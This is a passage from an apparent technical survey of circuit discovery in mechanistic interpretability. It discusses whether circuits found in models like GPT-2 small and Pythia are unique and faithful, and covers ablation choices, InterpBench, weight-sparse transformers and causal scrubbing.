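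The study also covers only one model and one task, although Mahale has registered a plan to repeat it on Pythia-160M. The 52% of specifications that produced no circuit were unevenly distributed across metrics. Nearly all specifications that used comprehensiveness, a metric based on removing the circuit, produced one, compared with only 22% of those that used sufficiency, which is based on keeping the circuit alone. As a result, comprehensiveness accounts for over half of the final set instead of a quarter. Mahale designed the program that turned circuits into statements, and other ways of describing a circuit might agree more or less often. Moving the boundaries between the size categories changed the overall disagreement only slightly, to between 70% and 77%.

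### Separately trained models

Researchers can't use the Jaccard index directly to compare circuits from two models trained from different random weights. The numbering of heads within a layer is arbitrary, so a name mover could be head 6 in one model and head 3 in the other, and the index would count the two as different. Researchers have to compare what the parts do instead, which requires interpreting each circuit.

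Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, studied small networks trained to combine elements of a mathematical group, such as two ways of shuffling a set of objects. They described a family of circuits based on the group's representations, which are ways of writing its elements as matrices. By their account, all the networks used circuits from this family, but which representations a network learned, and in what order, was arbitrary, so networks with the same general method had different circuits.

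That conclusion depends on a correct description of the method. *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (Stander, Yu and colleagues, 2024) analysed networks trained on the same kind of problem and proposed a different algorithm. Two teams can therefore disagree about what even very small networks have in common.

*LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) tracked circuits for tasks including IOI through the training of Pythia language models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Similar types of component appeared in different models after similar amounts of training. Within a model, the heads that filled a given role sometimes changed as training continued, while the overall algorithm stayed the same. A list of the heads in a circuit may therefore go out of date with further training, even if the description of the algorithm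 still holds. The models differed in size, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the training seed. That would require training the same model several times with different seeds.

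## Can several different circuits explain the same behaviour?

Larger samples of prompts reduce the disagreement between circuits that comes from noise, but they can't help when two different circuits meet the accepted criteria equally well on every prompt. Statisticians call this non-identifiability. If two parcels on a scale weigh 5 kilograms in total, weighing them together again gives a more precise total, but someone has to take one parcel off to find out whether they weigh 1 and 4 kilograms or 2 and 3.

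*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* stresses that identifiability depends on the question as well as the network. In the OR example, a faithfulness test can't distinguish between the two routes, but a completeness test resolves the ambiguity by requiring the circuit to include both.

### Listing every explanation of a tiny network

Nobody can list all the circuits in a language model, so Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained networks small enough to search exhaustively. Their main example computes XOR with two hidden layers of three neurons each. They ran every possible circuit with the rest of the network removed, and 85 got every answer right.

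They then tried to read each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate. A neuron often allows several readings. Suppose its activation is 0 when both inputs are 0, 0.5 when one of them is 1, and 1 when both are. The neuron can be read as OR if the cutoff for "on" is 0.25, and as AND if the cutoff is 0.75. The circuits had an average of 536 consistent readings each, for a total of about 45,500 explanations.

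Starting from an algorithm instead of a circuit didn't produce a unique explanation either. XOR can be described as "either input, but not both" or as "the first without the second, or the second without the first", and the two descriptions have different intermediate steps. Méloux and colleagues took two candidate algorithms and looked for neurons that could stand for their intermediate steps. A match was perfect if changing a step in the algorithm always had the same effect as changing the corresponding neurons in the network. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

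When the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit explanations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training a network to compute up to four gates at once reduced the number, which suggests that spare capacity is part of the cause. A larger network, trained to tell a handwritten 0 from a 1, had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers, which contained only ten neurons.

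These counts probably include many near-duplicates, since a circuit and the same circuit with an idle neuron added count as two. The circuits were also tested only for faithfulness, and a completeness test would have rejected any that left out a redundant route. Méloux and colleagues report that even a preference for simpler, sparser circuits could not single out one explanation in their experiments.

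### Penalising overlap

*All Circuits Lead to Rome* looks for the same problem in GPT-2 small. It uses DiscoGP, a discovery method that gives each edge $e$ an adjustable score $\ell_e$ and keeps the edge with probability roughly $\sigma(\ell_e)$, where $\sigma$ maps the score to between 0 and 1. The search adjusts the scores by gradient descent without changing the model's weights. It favours circuits that have few edges, do the task when every other edge is set to zero, and stop the model from doing the task when removed.

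After finding one circuit, $R$, the researchers repeat the search with an extra penalty for reusing its edges:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{overlap}} = \frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{e \in R} \sigma(\ell_e),$$

where $|E|$ is the number of edges in the model. If $R$ has 1,000 of the 32,491 edges and the new search keeps all of them, the penalty is about 0.031. If it keeps only 100, the penalty falls to 0.003.

For IOI, this produced two circuits that always preferred the right name.

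| | Circuit A | Circuit B |
|---|---|---|
| Edges | 1,158 | 1,289 |
| Accuracy of the circuit alone | 100% | 100% |
| Accuracy of the model without the circuit | 46.2% | 45.8% |

The two circuits share 96 edges, for a Jaccard index of 4.1%. Random sets of these sizes would share about 46 edges, for an index of 1.9%. On the other benchmark tasks, the index for the two circuits was between 5.1% and 11.0%.

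The researchers conclude that GPT-2 small has several mechanisms for IOI, all active in normal operation, unlike backup heads, which take over after damage. The last row of the table seems to conflict with this conclusion. Removing circuit A leaves 1,193 of circuit B's 1,289 edges in place, but the model then does no better than guessing between the two names. In the OR example, removing one route leaves the other working. Here, either the 96 shared edges are vital or the remaining edges interfere with circuit B, so the two circuits are not independent routes in the intact model.

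### The edges that every search kept

The researchers ran the penalised search 20 times for IOI. The circuits had 929 edges on average, but only 11 edges appeared in all of them. These 11 look like a small common core, since they appeared every time even though the search penalised reusing edges. If each search had picked about 3% of the edges independently, the expected number in all 20 circuits would be practically zero. The 11 edges alone also get more than 90% of the prompts right. The paper, however, treats the small overlap as evidence against a common core.

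Within this core, the researchers found a chain of three edges that gets 86.7% of the prompts right. It runs from the input to the first MLP block, then to the value input of head 10.7, and then to the output.

Head 10.7 is one of Wang and colleagues' negative name movers, which lower the logit of the name they attend to. Its wiring may explain how it could still give the right answer. Its query and key receive no input, so its attention can't depend on the words and should spread evenly over the prompt. "John" occurs twice and "Mary" once, so the head should lower "John" more. If this guess is right, the chain solves IOI by counting names, which is not how Wang and colleagues say the intact model does it.

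The paper argues that no single one of the three edges is necessary. Removing any one of them from the full model left accuracy at 99.8% or higher. Removing any two lowered it to about 31%, well below chance, so the model needs at least two of the three to stay accurate.

When the researchers banned all three edges, the search found no circuit with more than 80% accuracy on IOI, but it did find sparse circuits that worked well when run on ABBA and BABA prompts separately. They infer that the three edges seem essential only because IOI combines two tasks. But a circuit for ABBA prompts alone could succeed by always choosing the first name, without detecting that a name is repeated.

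### Found in the model or built by the search?

There are more than $10^{1900}$ ways to choose 1,000 edges from 32,491. A search that optimises directly for right answers may therefore assemble a working circuit from parts that the model normally uses differently. Zero ablation makes this easier because it puts the parts in a state that never occurs in the intact model.

Two comparisons in *All Circuits Lead to Rome* help show how much these choices matter. In one, the researchers ran ACDC on IOI several times, changing only the order in which it tried the heads within each layer. In the other, they changed the random seed of Edge Pruning, which also uses gradient descent to learn which edges to keep but resamples the rest instead of setting them to zero.

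| Method | Average edges | Edges in every run | Edges in at least one run | Share in every run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC, resampling | 353 | 174 | 608 | 29% |
| ACDC, zeros | 2,195 | 302 | 6,951 | 4% |
| Edge Pruning, matching the model's full output | 499 | 226 | 787 | 29% |
| Edge Pruning, rewarding only the right answer | 320 | 35 | 644 | 5% |

Zero ablation and rewarding only right answers each made the circuits much less consistent. The researchers argue that matching the full output only makes the method look stable, because it forces the search to keep edges unrelated to the task. Their argument is reasonable if the task is just to choose between two names, but a circuit meant to explain the model should behave like the model, and the stricter objective of matching the full output comes closer to testing that. The stricter versions still did not give a unique circuit, since 71%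 of the edges they ever selected were missing from at least one run.

The paper also proves that two circuits with little overlap will both preserve accuracy if the edges' effects on the logits approximately add, the two circuits' total effects nearly match, and the model prefers its answer by a wide enough margin. The theorem assumes that a matching pair exists, and the researchers argue that one should because there are so many possible combinations. This helps explain why a flexible search finds many faithful circuits, but it doesn't show that the model uses each of them as a separate mechanism. A useful control would be to run the same search on a network with random weights and see how often it still finds an accurate circuit.

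### Circuits for rare and common words

Makou and colleagues asked whether circuits with different edges also compute different things. They kept the copying task fixed and varied only how common the words were in Pythia's training data. Four conditions each used words from one frequency band, and a fifth sampled words from all four bands in proportion to their frequency. They ran ACDC on three datasets per condition in each of five models, which produced 75 circuits.

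The circuits looked somewhat specialised, because in every model two circuits from the same band overlapped slightly more than two from different bands. To test whether this reflected different computations, the researchers started with the edges that ACDC selected under all five conditions. They then added the edges selected under only one condition and measured how much accuracy rose on that condition and on the others.

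| Model | Jaccard index, same band | Jaccard index, different bands | Gain on own condition (points) | Gain on other conditions (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.80 | 0.76 | 12.2 | 9.9 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.59 | 0.56 | 30.4 | 28.2 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.45 | 0.43 | 45.0 | 43.4 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.48 | 0.47 | 51.3 | 48.5 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.39 | 0.37 | 75.6 | 73.3 |

The supposedly specialised edges helped almost as much with other words as with their own, which Makou and colleagues call phantom specialisation. Adding the same number of random edges raised accuracy by only 1 to 3 points. In models above 70 million parameters, the edges that ACDC selected under at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of the full circuits' performance. A smaller experiment on subject-verb agreement gave similar results.

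The circuits were not perfectly interchangeable. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits found on rarer words got 92% right on more common words, while circuits found on common words got only 72% right on rarer words. Makou and colleagues attribute the difference to the rare-word circuits being larger.

They also replaced the full model's residual stream at the last position with the stream from a prompt in another band. In the four larger models, the output changed to the other prompt's answer at least 94% of the time. But the swap worked best near the end of the network, for example after layer 23 of 24 in Pythia-410M. By then the model may already have copied the answer, so a successful swap is only weak evidence of how the model found it.

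The positive control, which checks that the test can detect different mechanisms when they exist, is stronger evidence. Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to either copy a word from earlier in the prompt or recall one from a memorised table, depending on the first token. In six models, they confirmed by ablation that copying depended on attention heads and recall on MLP blocks.

They then ran the same analysis on these six models. Circuits for the same route had an average Jaccard index of 0.79 and transferred almost perfectly. Circuits for different routes had an index of 0.21, and the edges specific to one route did not help on the other. The analysis can therefore detect a large difference between mechanisms, although two routes that both run through attention heads might be harder to tell apart.

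### Do the circuits fail on the same prompts?

Mahale argues against the idea of phantom specialisation on the grounds that interchangeable versions of one mechanism should succeed and fail on the same prompts, but circuits from different settings showed near-chance agreement (a kappa of 0.015).

Makou and colleagues, by contrast, report that pairs of circuits agreed on 78–93% of examples in models above 70 million parameters. But accurate circuits agree often even when their errors are unrelated. The circuits for Pythia-1.4B were right about 88% of the time, so two of them would agree by chance on

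$$0.88^2 + 0.12^2 \approx 79\%$$

of examples. For Pythia-410M, where the circuits were right about 96% of the time, the figure is 92%. The reported range is therefore close to what unrelated errors would produce. The two studies may have found much the same pattern, in which circuits reach similar accuracy but fail on different examples.

Unrelated errors don't prove that the mechanisms differ. Two incomplete copies of the same mechanism could fail on different prompts, because each is missing different edges and so receives different parts of the corrupted input. Kappa also doesn't measure how strongly a circuit favours its answer. Comparing the circuits' logit differences prompt by prompt would provide more evidence, and so would making the same change inside both circuits and comparing the effects.

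The studies also sampled very different circuits. Makou and colleagues used one discovery method, one replacement value and one threshold per model, whereas Mahale varied all three and included many circuits that could hardly do the task. The low kappa among Mahale's more accurate circuits is harder to dismiss, but Mahale did not test whether they transfer as Makou and colleagues' circuits do.

### What to do with several circuits

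One option is to accept that a circuit is one of many. Méloux and colleagues compare this to the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics, which describe the world differently but make the same predictions. They suggest that uniqueness may not matter if an explanation helps people predict or control the network. For example, someone who wants to disable IOI could remove circuit A without caring that circuit B exists. But the comparison with mechanics is limited, because two circuits that give the same answers on ordinary prompts can make different predictions about the effect of cutting a particular edge, and at most one will be right.

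Makou and colleagues recommend extracting a circuit at least three times and keeping the edges that appear in most of the results. Keeping only the edges that appear every time is too strict. In their study, the edges common to all five conditions recovered 71% of the full circuits' accuracy in the smallest model but only 14% in the largest. However, majority voting can miss an alternative circuit. In the OR example, if two-thirds of the searches return $C_1$ and the rest return $C_2$, the vote yields only $C_1$.

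*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends reporting the whole set of explanations that fit, or a probability distribution over them. For a circuit, this could mean listing how often each edge appears across searches. But such a list may not show which edges belong together. If $C_1$ and $C_2$ each turn up half the time, every edge has a frequency of 50%. The frequencies also depend partly on the discovery method, so they aren't probabilities that the model uses an edge. Running many searches can take a lot of compute, and the 75 circuits for the copying task took about 736 hours of GPU time.

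The paper's main remedy for redundant routes is to test explanations under more kinds of intervention. If at least one explanation fits all the results exactly, adding interventions can only shrink the set that fits. Choosing the simplest explanation is less reliable, because two routes may be mirror images of each other and so equally simple. Wang and colleagues' completeness criterion already adds interventions in this way. But more interventions don't guarantee a single explanation. All 159 matches in the XOR network had passed a test that changed the network's internal values and checked the output each time.

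## Does a high faithfulness score mean the right mechanism was found?

Nobody knows the true IOI circuit in GPT-2 small, so researchers can't directly check whether the most faithful candidate is the right one. Some have therefore built transformers with known mechanisms and used them to test discovery methods and scores.

### Programs compiled into weights

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) describes the compiler behind two of Shi and colleagues' test circuits. The programs are written in RASP, a language whose operations correspond to parts of a transformer. The compiler turns operations that act on each token separately into MLP blocks, and operations that gather information from other tokens into attention heads. It gives each variable its own dimensions in the residual stream.

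At each position, one program computes the fraction of tokens so far that are "x". On the input "x a c x", the compiled model works in two steps.

1. An MLP block writes 1 at every "x" and 0 elsewhere, giving 1, 0, 0, 1.
2. An attention head averages these values over the tokens so far, giving 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2.

Conmy and colleagues tested three discovery methods on this model and on one that reverses a sequence. The methods did not fully recover the correct circuit, even though it looks obvious. The three were ACDC, subnetwork probing (which learns by gradient descent what to keep) and a gradient-based ranking of heads.

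Miller and colleagues attribute the failure on the first program to a single edge from the input directly to the attention head. The head uses this edge only for each token's position. Positions are the same in every prompt, so resampling preserves this information, while zero ablation removes it. Conmy and colleagues had included the edge in the correct circuit, which is right under zero ablation, but the discovery methods used or approximated resampling. Miller and colleagues redefined the correct circuit as the edges needed under resampling, and adapted the other two methods to score edges, as ACDC does. All three methods then recovered the circuit perfectly for both programs.

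So even someone who has the model's source code can't say which edges belong in the circuit without specifying an ablation. The redefinition also leaves out a step of the program, the head's use of position. The three methods recovered only the part of the computation that varies between prompts.

### Training a known circuit into a model

Compiled transformers differ greatly from trained ones because most of their weights are zero and much of the network is idle. In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) instead trained transformers to contain a chosen circuit. Of their 86 models, 85 implement RASP programs and one implements a simplified IOI circuit. They assign each step of the program to a component and train the model to meet three requirements.

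- The model gives the right answers.
- If a component with an assigned step takes its value from another prompt, the output changes as the program's output would.
- If a component without an assigned step takes its value from another prompt, the output stays the same.

An earlier training method lacked the third requirement. Suppose the program computes $3x+2$, the component assigned to it does the same, and two unassigned components add $x$ and $-x$. These additions cancel, so the output is correct, and the assigned component passes its swap test. But when $x=1$, replacing the value of the component that adds $x$ with its value from a prompt where $x=5$ changes the output from 5 to 9, which the third requirement penalises.

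Gupta and colleagues trained their 16 main models until they passed every swap on held-out inputs. Under mean ablation, only the circuit's components affected the output, as expected. Under zero ablation, components outside the circuit also affected it, because they can still contribute a constant that zeroing removes. The researchers acknowledge that this may mean the circuits are "not entirely true", but add that zero ablation is widely considered unreliable.

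They then measured how well five discovery methods separated the circuit's edges from the rest. ACDC did best, though not significantly better than EAP-IG, and plain EAP did poorly. ACDC was also clearly better than subnetwork probing ($p \approx 0.0004$), whereas Conmy and colleagues had found no clear difference between the two on a handful of tasks.

### Overlap with a published circuit

For ordinary models, researchers often treat a hand-made circuit as the correct answer and judge a discovery method by how much of that circuit it finds. Hanna and colleagues argue that measuring this overlap is no substitute for measuring faithfulness. EAP's circuits in GPT-2 small share many nodes with hand-made ones, yet on subject-verb agreement they were completely unfaithful until they had 1,000 edges, because EAP had scored the essential edge from the token vectors to the first MLP block too low.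 Leaving out a single edge can make a circuit unfaithful while hardly changing its overlap with the hand-made one.

Hanna and colleagues also ran circuits for nine tasks on one another's prompts. Node overlap and faithfulness were strongly correlated, at 0.86, but partly because circuits that share almost no nodes fail on each other's tasks. When overlap is moderate, it predicts little about faithfulness. The circuit for naming a capital's country and the circuit for naming a category ("diamonds, and other gems") have a Jaccard index of 0.58 for nodes. The category circuit reached a faithfulness of 0.61 on capitals, but the capitals circuit reached only 0.2 on categories. The circuits for two variants of the greater-than task had a similar index, 0.64, and transferred well in both directions.

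A circuit found by hand may also be a poor standard for judging other circuits. In a later test that resampled the rest of the model, the published circuit for the Python documentation task gave the same answer as the full model on only 34% of prompts.

### When the score prefers the worse circuit

That figure comes from Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, who asked whether faithfulness can prefer the worse of two circuits of the same size. They score each circuit twice. $F$ is the negative of the average KL divergence from the full model on 100 prompts, so higher is better. $Q$ is the share of answers on another 100 prompts that match the full model's when everything outside the circuit is resampled. (For the greater-than task, $Q$ is the share of answers that are valid later years.) If $B$ is the circuit with the higher $Q$ and $W$ the one with the lower,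 faithfulness misranks the pair when

$$Q(B) > Q(W) \quad \text{but} \quad F(W) > F(B).$$

In the first experiment, Geng and colleagues edited published circuits for four language-model tasks instead of running a discovery method. They replaced between one part and 75% of the parts with others from outside the circuit, keeping the size fixed, and compared the edited circuits with one another. They always computed $Q$ with resampling, but computed $F$ with each of three replacement values. The table gives the share of pairs that $F$ misranked and, in brackets, how many percentage points lower $Q$ was, on average, for the circuit that $F$ ranked higher in those pairs.

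| Task | Resampling | Means | Zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 6.1% (2.8) | 24.7% (6.3) | 19.5% (15.0) |
| Greater-than | 4.4% (1.2) | 6.2% (1.1) | 53.4% (25.5) |
| Python documentation | 5.6% (1.5) | 12.7% (3.6) | 18.6% (5.5) |
| Acronyms | 7.8% (4.0) | 20.2% (15.7) | 33.8% (25.5) |

With zero ablation on the greater-than task, the faithfulness score did no better than chance. Across ten InterpBench models, the rate under resampling ranged from 0.7% to 16.3%.

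Geng and colleagues then ran four discovery methods with 30 seeds per task and compared circuits found by the same method. Edge-SP is subnetwork probing applied to edges. These are the results for the four language-model tasks.

| Method | Misranked, resampling | Average loss of $Q$ in those pairs | Misranked, zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% | 1.8 points | 44.1% |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% | 1.1 points | 37.6% |
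| ACDC | 20.6% | 0.9 points | 39.9% |
| Edge-SP | 13.2% | 2.0 points | 42.9% |

Changing the metric made little difference. Across the four methods, KL divergence misranked 18.0% of pairs under resampling, logit difference 16.4% and probability difference 17.6%.

Geng and colleagues attribute the misrankings to what they call context distortion. The parts inside a circuit still receive signals from outside it, and an ablation replaces those signals. A circuit may then score well because it happens to work well with the replacements. To test this, they selected 100 misranked pairs in which the error appeared on both sets of prompts and the loss of $Q$ was at least 0.5 points. For each pair, they restored some of the replaced signals to their values in the intact model, trying up to 50 random selections. In 96 of the 100 pairs, at least one selection made $F$ rank the circuit with the higher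 $Q$ first, both on the prompts used for the search and on the held-out ones. In 60 pairs, restoring about 5% of the eligible groups of signals was enough to correct the ranking.

### How good is the yardstick?

$Q$ is itself an ablation score, since it measures the circuit's answers with everything else resampled. When $F$ uses mean or zero ablation, a misranking is therefore a disagreement between two ablations, which Miller and colleagues' results already lead us to expect. The largest figures in the first table show that zero ablation and resampling often disagree about which circuit is better, but they don't show which of the two is right.

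When $F$ also uses resampling, the two scores differ only in their prompts and in what they measure. Suppose a model chooses between two words and gives the right one a probability of 0.60 on each of ten prompts. One circuit gives that word 0.95 every time. Another gives it 0.60 on nine prompts and 0.45 on the tenth. The first circuit's top answer always matches the model's, so its $Q$ is 100%, while the second's differs on one prompt, so its $Q$ is 90%. But the average KL divergence is 0.56 for the first and 0.005 for the second. $F$ therefore ranks the second circuit higher, which Geng and colleagues' definition counts as a misranking, although the second is arguably the better copy of the model. They note that the two measures need not agree, and treat the size of the loss as the important question.

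Losses under resampling are mostly small. Among the misranked pairs of edited language-model circuits, the median loss was one percentage point, or roughly three answers in 300. With only 100 test prompts, a gap of that size could easily be noise. Geng and colleagues found a loss of at least five points in 333 of about 50,500 total pairs (0.7%).

The restoration experiment avoids some of this noise by using only errors that appeared on both sets of prompts. But Geng and colleagues acknowledge that signals from the intact model may carry the information that a circuit fails to compute. A close ranking also has many chances to flip in 50 attempts. A useful control is to run the same search on correctly ranked pairs and count how often it makes the ranking wrong.

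The InterpBench results are more informative because those models were trained to contain the reference circuit. In one model, zero ablation wrongly scored an edited circuit above the true one in 72% of comparisons, and those edited circuits agreed with the model 61 points less often on average. This is good evidence against using zero ablation in these models. With resampling, such errors occurred in at most 9.3% of comparisons in any model, and the average drop in agreement was below 0.4 points.

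Even a perfect $Q$ doesn't identify the true circuit. EAP-IG's circuits had an average $Q$ at least as high as the true circuit's in all ten InterpBench models. In one model they averaged 100%, against 97.8% for the true circuit. This may be partly because Geng and colleagues expressed the true circuits as edges by keeping every outgoing edge of each component, which in one case turned 30 edges into 587. Another circuit of the same size could then keep the essential edges and replace the others with edges that raise $Q$. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that matching outputs does not establish that a circuit is the actual mechanism.

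### The dispute over weight-sparse transformers

Another approach is to train models that are easier to analyze. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, a paper from OpenAI, describes transformers trained on Python code in which as few as one in a thousand weights are nonzero. For each of 20 simple tasks, a pruning algorithm learned which nodes to keep and replaced the rest with their mean activations, minimizing the circuit's size while reaching a target loss. A node could be as small as a single neuron or a single channel of an attention head. The resulting circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models (models without forced zeros) of similar ability.

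One circuit uses 12 nodes and 9 edges to close a string with the right kind of quotation mark. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark and another records whether it is single or double. An attention head then finds the mark and copies its type to the end of the string. A second circuit determines how many brackets close a list by averaging a bracket signal over the preceding text. The researchers predicted that a long list would dilute this average and cause mistakes, and it did, both in the unpruned model and in dense models of similar ability. This is stronger evidence than a faithfulness score because the researchers used the circuit to correctly predict a failure of the whole model on new inputs.

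A replication on models trained on simple stories also found that sparse models usually had smaller, readable circuits, but it identified several ways a readable circuit can misdescribe the model.

- **Pruning can solve a task the model never learned.** The replication invented a nonsense task in which a sentence with a male name had to continue with "is" and one with a female name with "when". Pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was more than 95% accurate. The ordinary task of choosing "he" or "she" needed about 10.
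- **Parts can change their role.** In the full model, one attention head looked mainly at the name. In the pruned model it attended equally to every word, and the circuit worked only because the nodes it copied from were nearly silent except at names. Another node responded to male names in the full model and to female names in the pruned one.
- **The circuit can follow a different rule.** In a simplified IOI task, the model had to choose "him" or "her" to match the first of two people. Pruning used only pairs of opposite gender, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the pronoun that did not fit the second person. Of 100 pruning runs, 77 reached the target loss, and many of those circuits gave the right pronoun almost no probability when both people had the same gender. The full model gave it 81%.

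These failures count against the pruning algorithm more than against sparse training. The replication also mostly used zero ablation, because it gave smaller circuits, whereas OpenAI's researchers used mean ablation. With mean ablation, the circuit for choosing a pronoun had around 100 nodes and may have been more faithful. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) tests weights one at a time and reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights can be interpreted individually, far more than in dense models. This is separate support for sparse training, although an interpretable weight can still be part of an unfaithful circuit.

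Pruning can go wrong like this because it chooses what to ablate as well as what to keep. If two nodes have opposite effects, like the parts that added 3 and −3 in the minimality example, a search can ablate both, leave the score unchanged and report a smaller circuit. A large graph has many such combinations, and a search that rewards small circuits will tend to find them. LayerNorm adds to the problem by magnifying what the few remaining nodes write, as it does in self-repair. When the replication held LayerNorm at its original scale, the circuits became much larger.

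One remedy is to ablate random subsets of the nodes outside the circuit instead of always ablating all of them. A subset that contains only one of the two cancelling nodes will reveal the problem. An adversarial search for the most damaging subset is a stricter test, but if it can choose a new subset for every prompt, it can exploit random noise and make even a faithful circuit fail. Some researchers therefore require the search to use one subset for a whole batch of prompts.

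### A language model with known neurons

The Sparse Transformer of Korznikov and colleagues, which allows only eight active neurons per MLP block, provides a different kind of reference for checking a circuit. In a test of interpretability, a language model wrote a description of each neuron and then used it to predict when the neuron would be active. The predictions were right 87% of the time, compared with 61% for a dense model with the same loss and 50% for guessing. For 14 of 15 further prompts, a circuit of at most 50 neurons kept 95% of the right word's probability, and the median circuit had 12 neurons.

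Since each block's output is a sum of eight known vectors, the researchers could check whether methods that split activations into learned features recover those vectors. A sparse autoencoder, which learns to rebuild the block's output from a few features, had an error of only 3.8%, but its features had an average cosine similarity of just 0.47 with the true vectors, where 1 is a perfect match. A transcoder, which learns to predict the block's output from its input, had an error of 1% and a similarity of 0.71. A method can therefore reproduce the output closely using features that differ substantially from the true vectors. This ground truth covers only the neurons. Nobody knows which of them make up the true circuit for a given prompt, so the model can't be used to check whether the 12-neuron circuits are correct.

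### From built models to ordinary ones

Gupta and colleagues defend testing methods on small built models by arguing that a method that can't find an accurate circuit in one won't give faithful results in a state-of-the-art language model. This doesn't follow if the failure is peculiar to the built models, which it may be. InterpBench models had very small gradients, possibly because the researchers trained the models to perfect scores, and small gradients would put plain EAP at a disadvantage. InterpBench may also make resampling look better than it is, because its models were trained to withstand that specific intervention.

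Success on InterpBench carries over to language models even less reliably. Each InterpBench model performs one small task, while a language model uses the same components for many. EAP-IG matched ACDC on InterpBench, but in the larger Pythia models that Makou and colleagues studied, its circuits recovered far less of the model's accuracy. Geng and colleagues also found more misranking in language models. Under resampling, 18.0% of pairs of circuits from discovery methods were misranked on the language-model tasks, compared with 8.7% on InterpBench.

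The OpenAI researchers tried to link the two kinds of model more directly. They trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with "bridges" that translate the activations of each into those of the other. In the sparse model, they changed a channel that records the type of quotation mark, then translated the change into the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. A similar change to a channel that affects whether a line of code ends in a colon had a weaker effect. The researchers chose both channels by hand, and they call the results preliminary. The experiments suggest that the dense model represents and uses similar information, but it could still process that information through a different circuit.

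## How is a claim about what the parts compute tested?

The IOI circuit's faithfulness score doesn't depend on whether Wang and colleagues' account of what its heads do is correct. To test such an account, researchers write it as an algorithm and check whether changes inside the network have the effects the algorithm predicts.

### Causal scrubbing

*Causal Scrubbing*, a 2022 post from the AI safety lab Redwood Research, tests a hypothesis by making all the replacements that should be harmless if the hypothesis is true. The hypothesis consists of the network's graph, a simpler graph whose nodes have stated meanings, and a mapping between the two. The test works backwards from the output.

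1. Pick a reference input at random from the dataset.
2. For each relevant part, look up the value of the matching node in the simpler graph. Then randomly pick another input that gives that node the same value.
3. For irrelevant parts, take the activations from any random input.
4. Repeat the process for whatever feeds into each relevant part, with the newly picked input as the reference.
5. Run the network with all these replacements, and compare its average performance with that of the intact network.

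Suppose a model reads three random digits from 0 to 9. According to the hypothesis, part A checks whether the first digit is above 3, part B checks whether the second is above 3, part D outputs "true" if either check succeeds, and the third digit is irrelevant. On the reference input 5, 1, 7, D should output "true". For D, the procedure might pick another input that gives "true", such as 2, 8, 4. On that input A's check fails and B's succeeds, so A can take its activation from 1, 9, 6, where its check also fails, and B from 7, 6, 0, where its check also succeeds. If the hypothesis is right, D still outputs "true", even though A's activation now comes from a first digit of 1 instead of 5 and B's from a second digit of 6 instead of 1.

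Now suppose that A really checks whether the first digit is above 5, and that the model's answers are all correct because the task uses the same rule. Under the hypothesis, a first digit of 4 is interchangeable with an 8, so scrubbing changes some answers. Accuracy falls from 100% to 85.5%. Shuffling the right answers among the inputs would give 63.5%, so the hypothesis recovers

$$\frac{85.5 - 63.5}{100 - 63.5} \approx 60\%$$

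of the performance. Redwood Research uses the same scale, but with the model's loss instead of its accuracy.

One of its test cases was a small transformer that decides whether a string of parentheses is balanced. The hypothesis was that two heads check whether the string starts with an open parenthesis and has equal numbers of each kind, while a third checks that no parenthesis closes before it opens. A version that also specified how the first two heads do this recovered 88% of the model's performance. Specifying only how the third head does its check gave 84%, and specifying the details for all three heads gave 72%. A more detailed hypothesis has more ways to fail because it allows more replacements, which here came from up to 51 different inputs in a single run.

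In a two-layer model, they also tested the standard account of induction, in which a head finds an earlier copy of the current token and predicts the token that followed it. This account recovered only 35%. Several additions, including letting the head match three consecutive tokens instead of one, raised this to 86%.

### How a wrong hypothesis can pass

In *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* (2023), Scheurer, Phil3 and colleagues tried the method on small artificial graphs whose workings they knew. One graph added four digits in a fixed order, and they used causal scrubbing to test each of the 24 possible orders as a hypothesis. The correct order gave zero loss, and the loss grew as the proposed order got further from the correct one.

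But they also found wrong hypotheses that passed because errors cancelled. One graph adds up a list of numbers, but its answer is always 2 too high. The last number in each list is either 1 or −1, and the false hypothesis is that the graph ignores it. Scrubbing therefore replaces the last number with one from a random list. Half the time it stays the same, so the error is still 2. A quarter of the time −1 becomes 1 and the error rises to 4, and a quarter of the time 1 becomes −1 and the error falls to 0. The average error is still 2, so the hypothesis recovers 100% of the performance.

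Scheurer and colleagues recommend looking at the loss on each input, which would reveal the changes. They add that cancellation is more likely when the model does badly at the task, since scrubbing can then improve some answers. In the three-digit model, for example, suppose the right answers depend on a cutoff of 3 but A uses 5. The original and scrubbed models are then both right 92% of the time, so the mistaken hypothesis that recovered 60% before now recovers 100%.

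Redwood Research acknowledges other ways in which a false or incomplete hypothesis can pass.

- **Correlated features.** In ordinary IOI prompts, the repeated name is always the subject of the second clause. Scrubbing on these prompts can't distinguish a head that detects repetition from one that detects the subject. It would take prompts like those of Nainani and colleagues, in which both names appear twice.
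- **Missing opponents.** If a hypothesis omits the negative name movers, scrubbing scrambles their activations, which can make the rest of the account look better than it is.
- **Vague claims.** If a single node stands for a whole computation, the hypothesis passes however the network carries that computation out.

The lab suggests letting a critic make the hypothesis more specific in whatever way changes the score most. This would expose the second and third problems, but dealing with correlated features requires new data.

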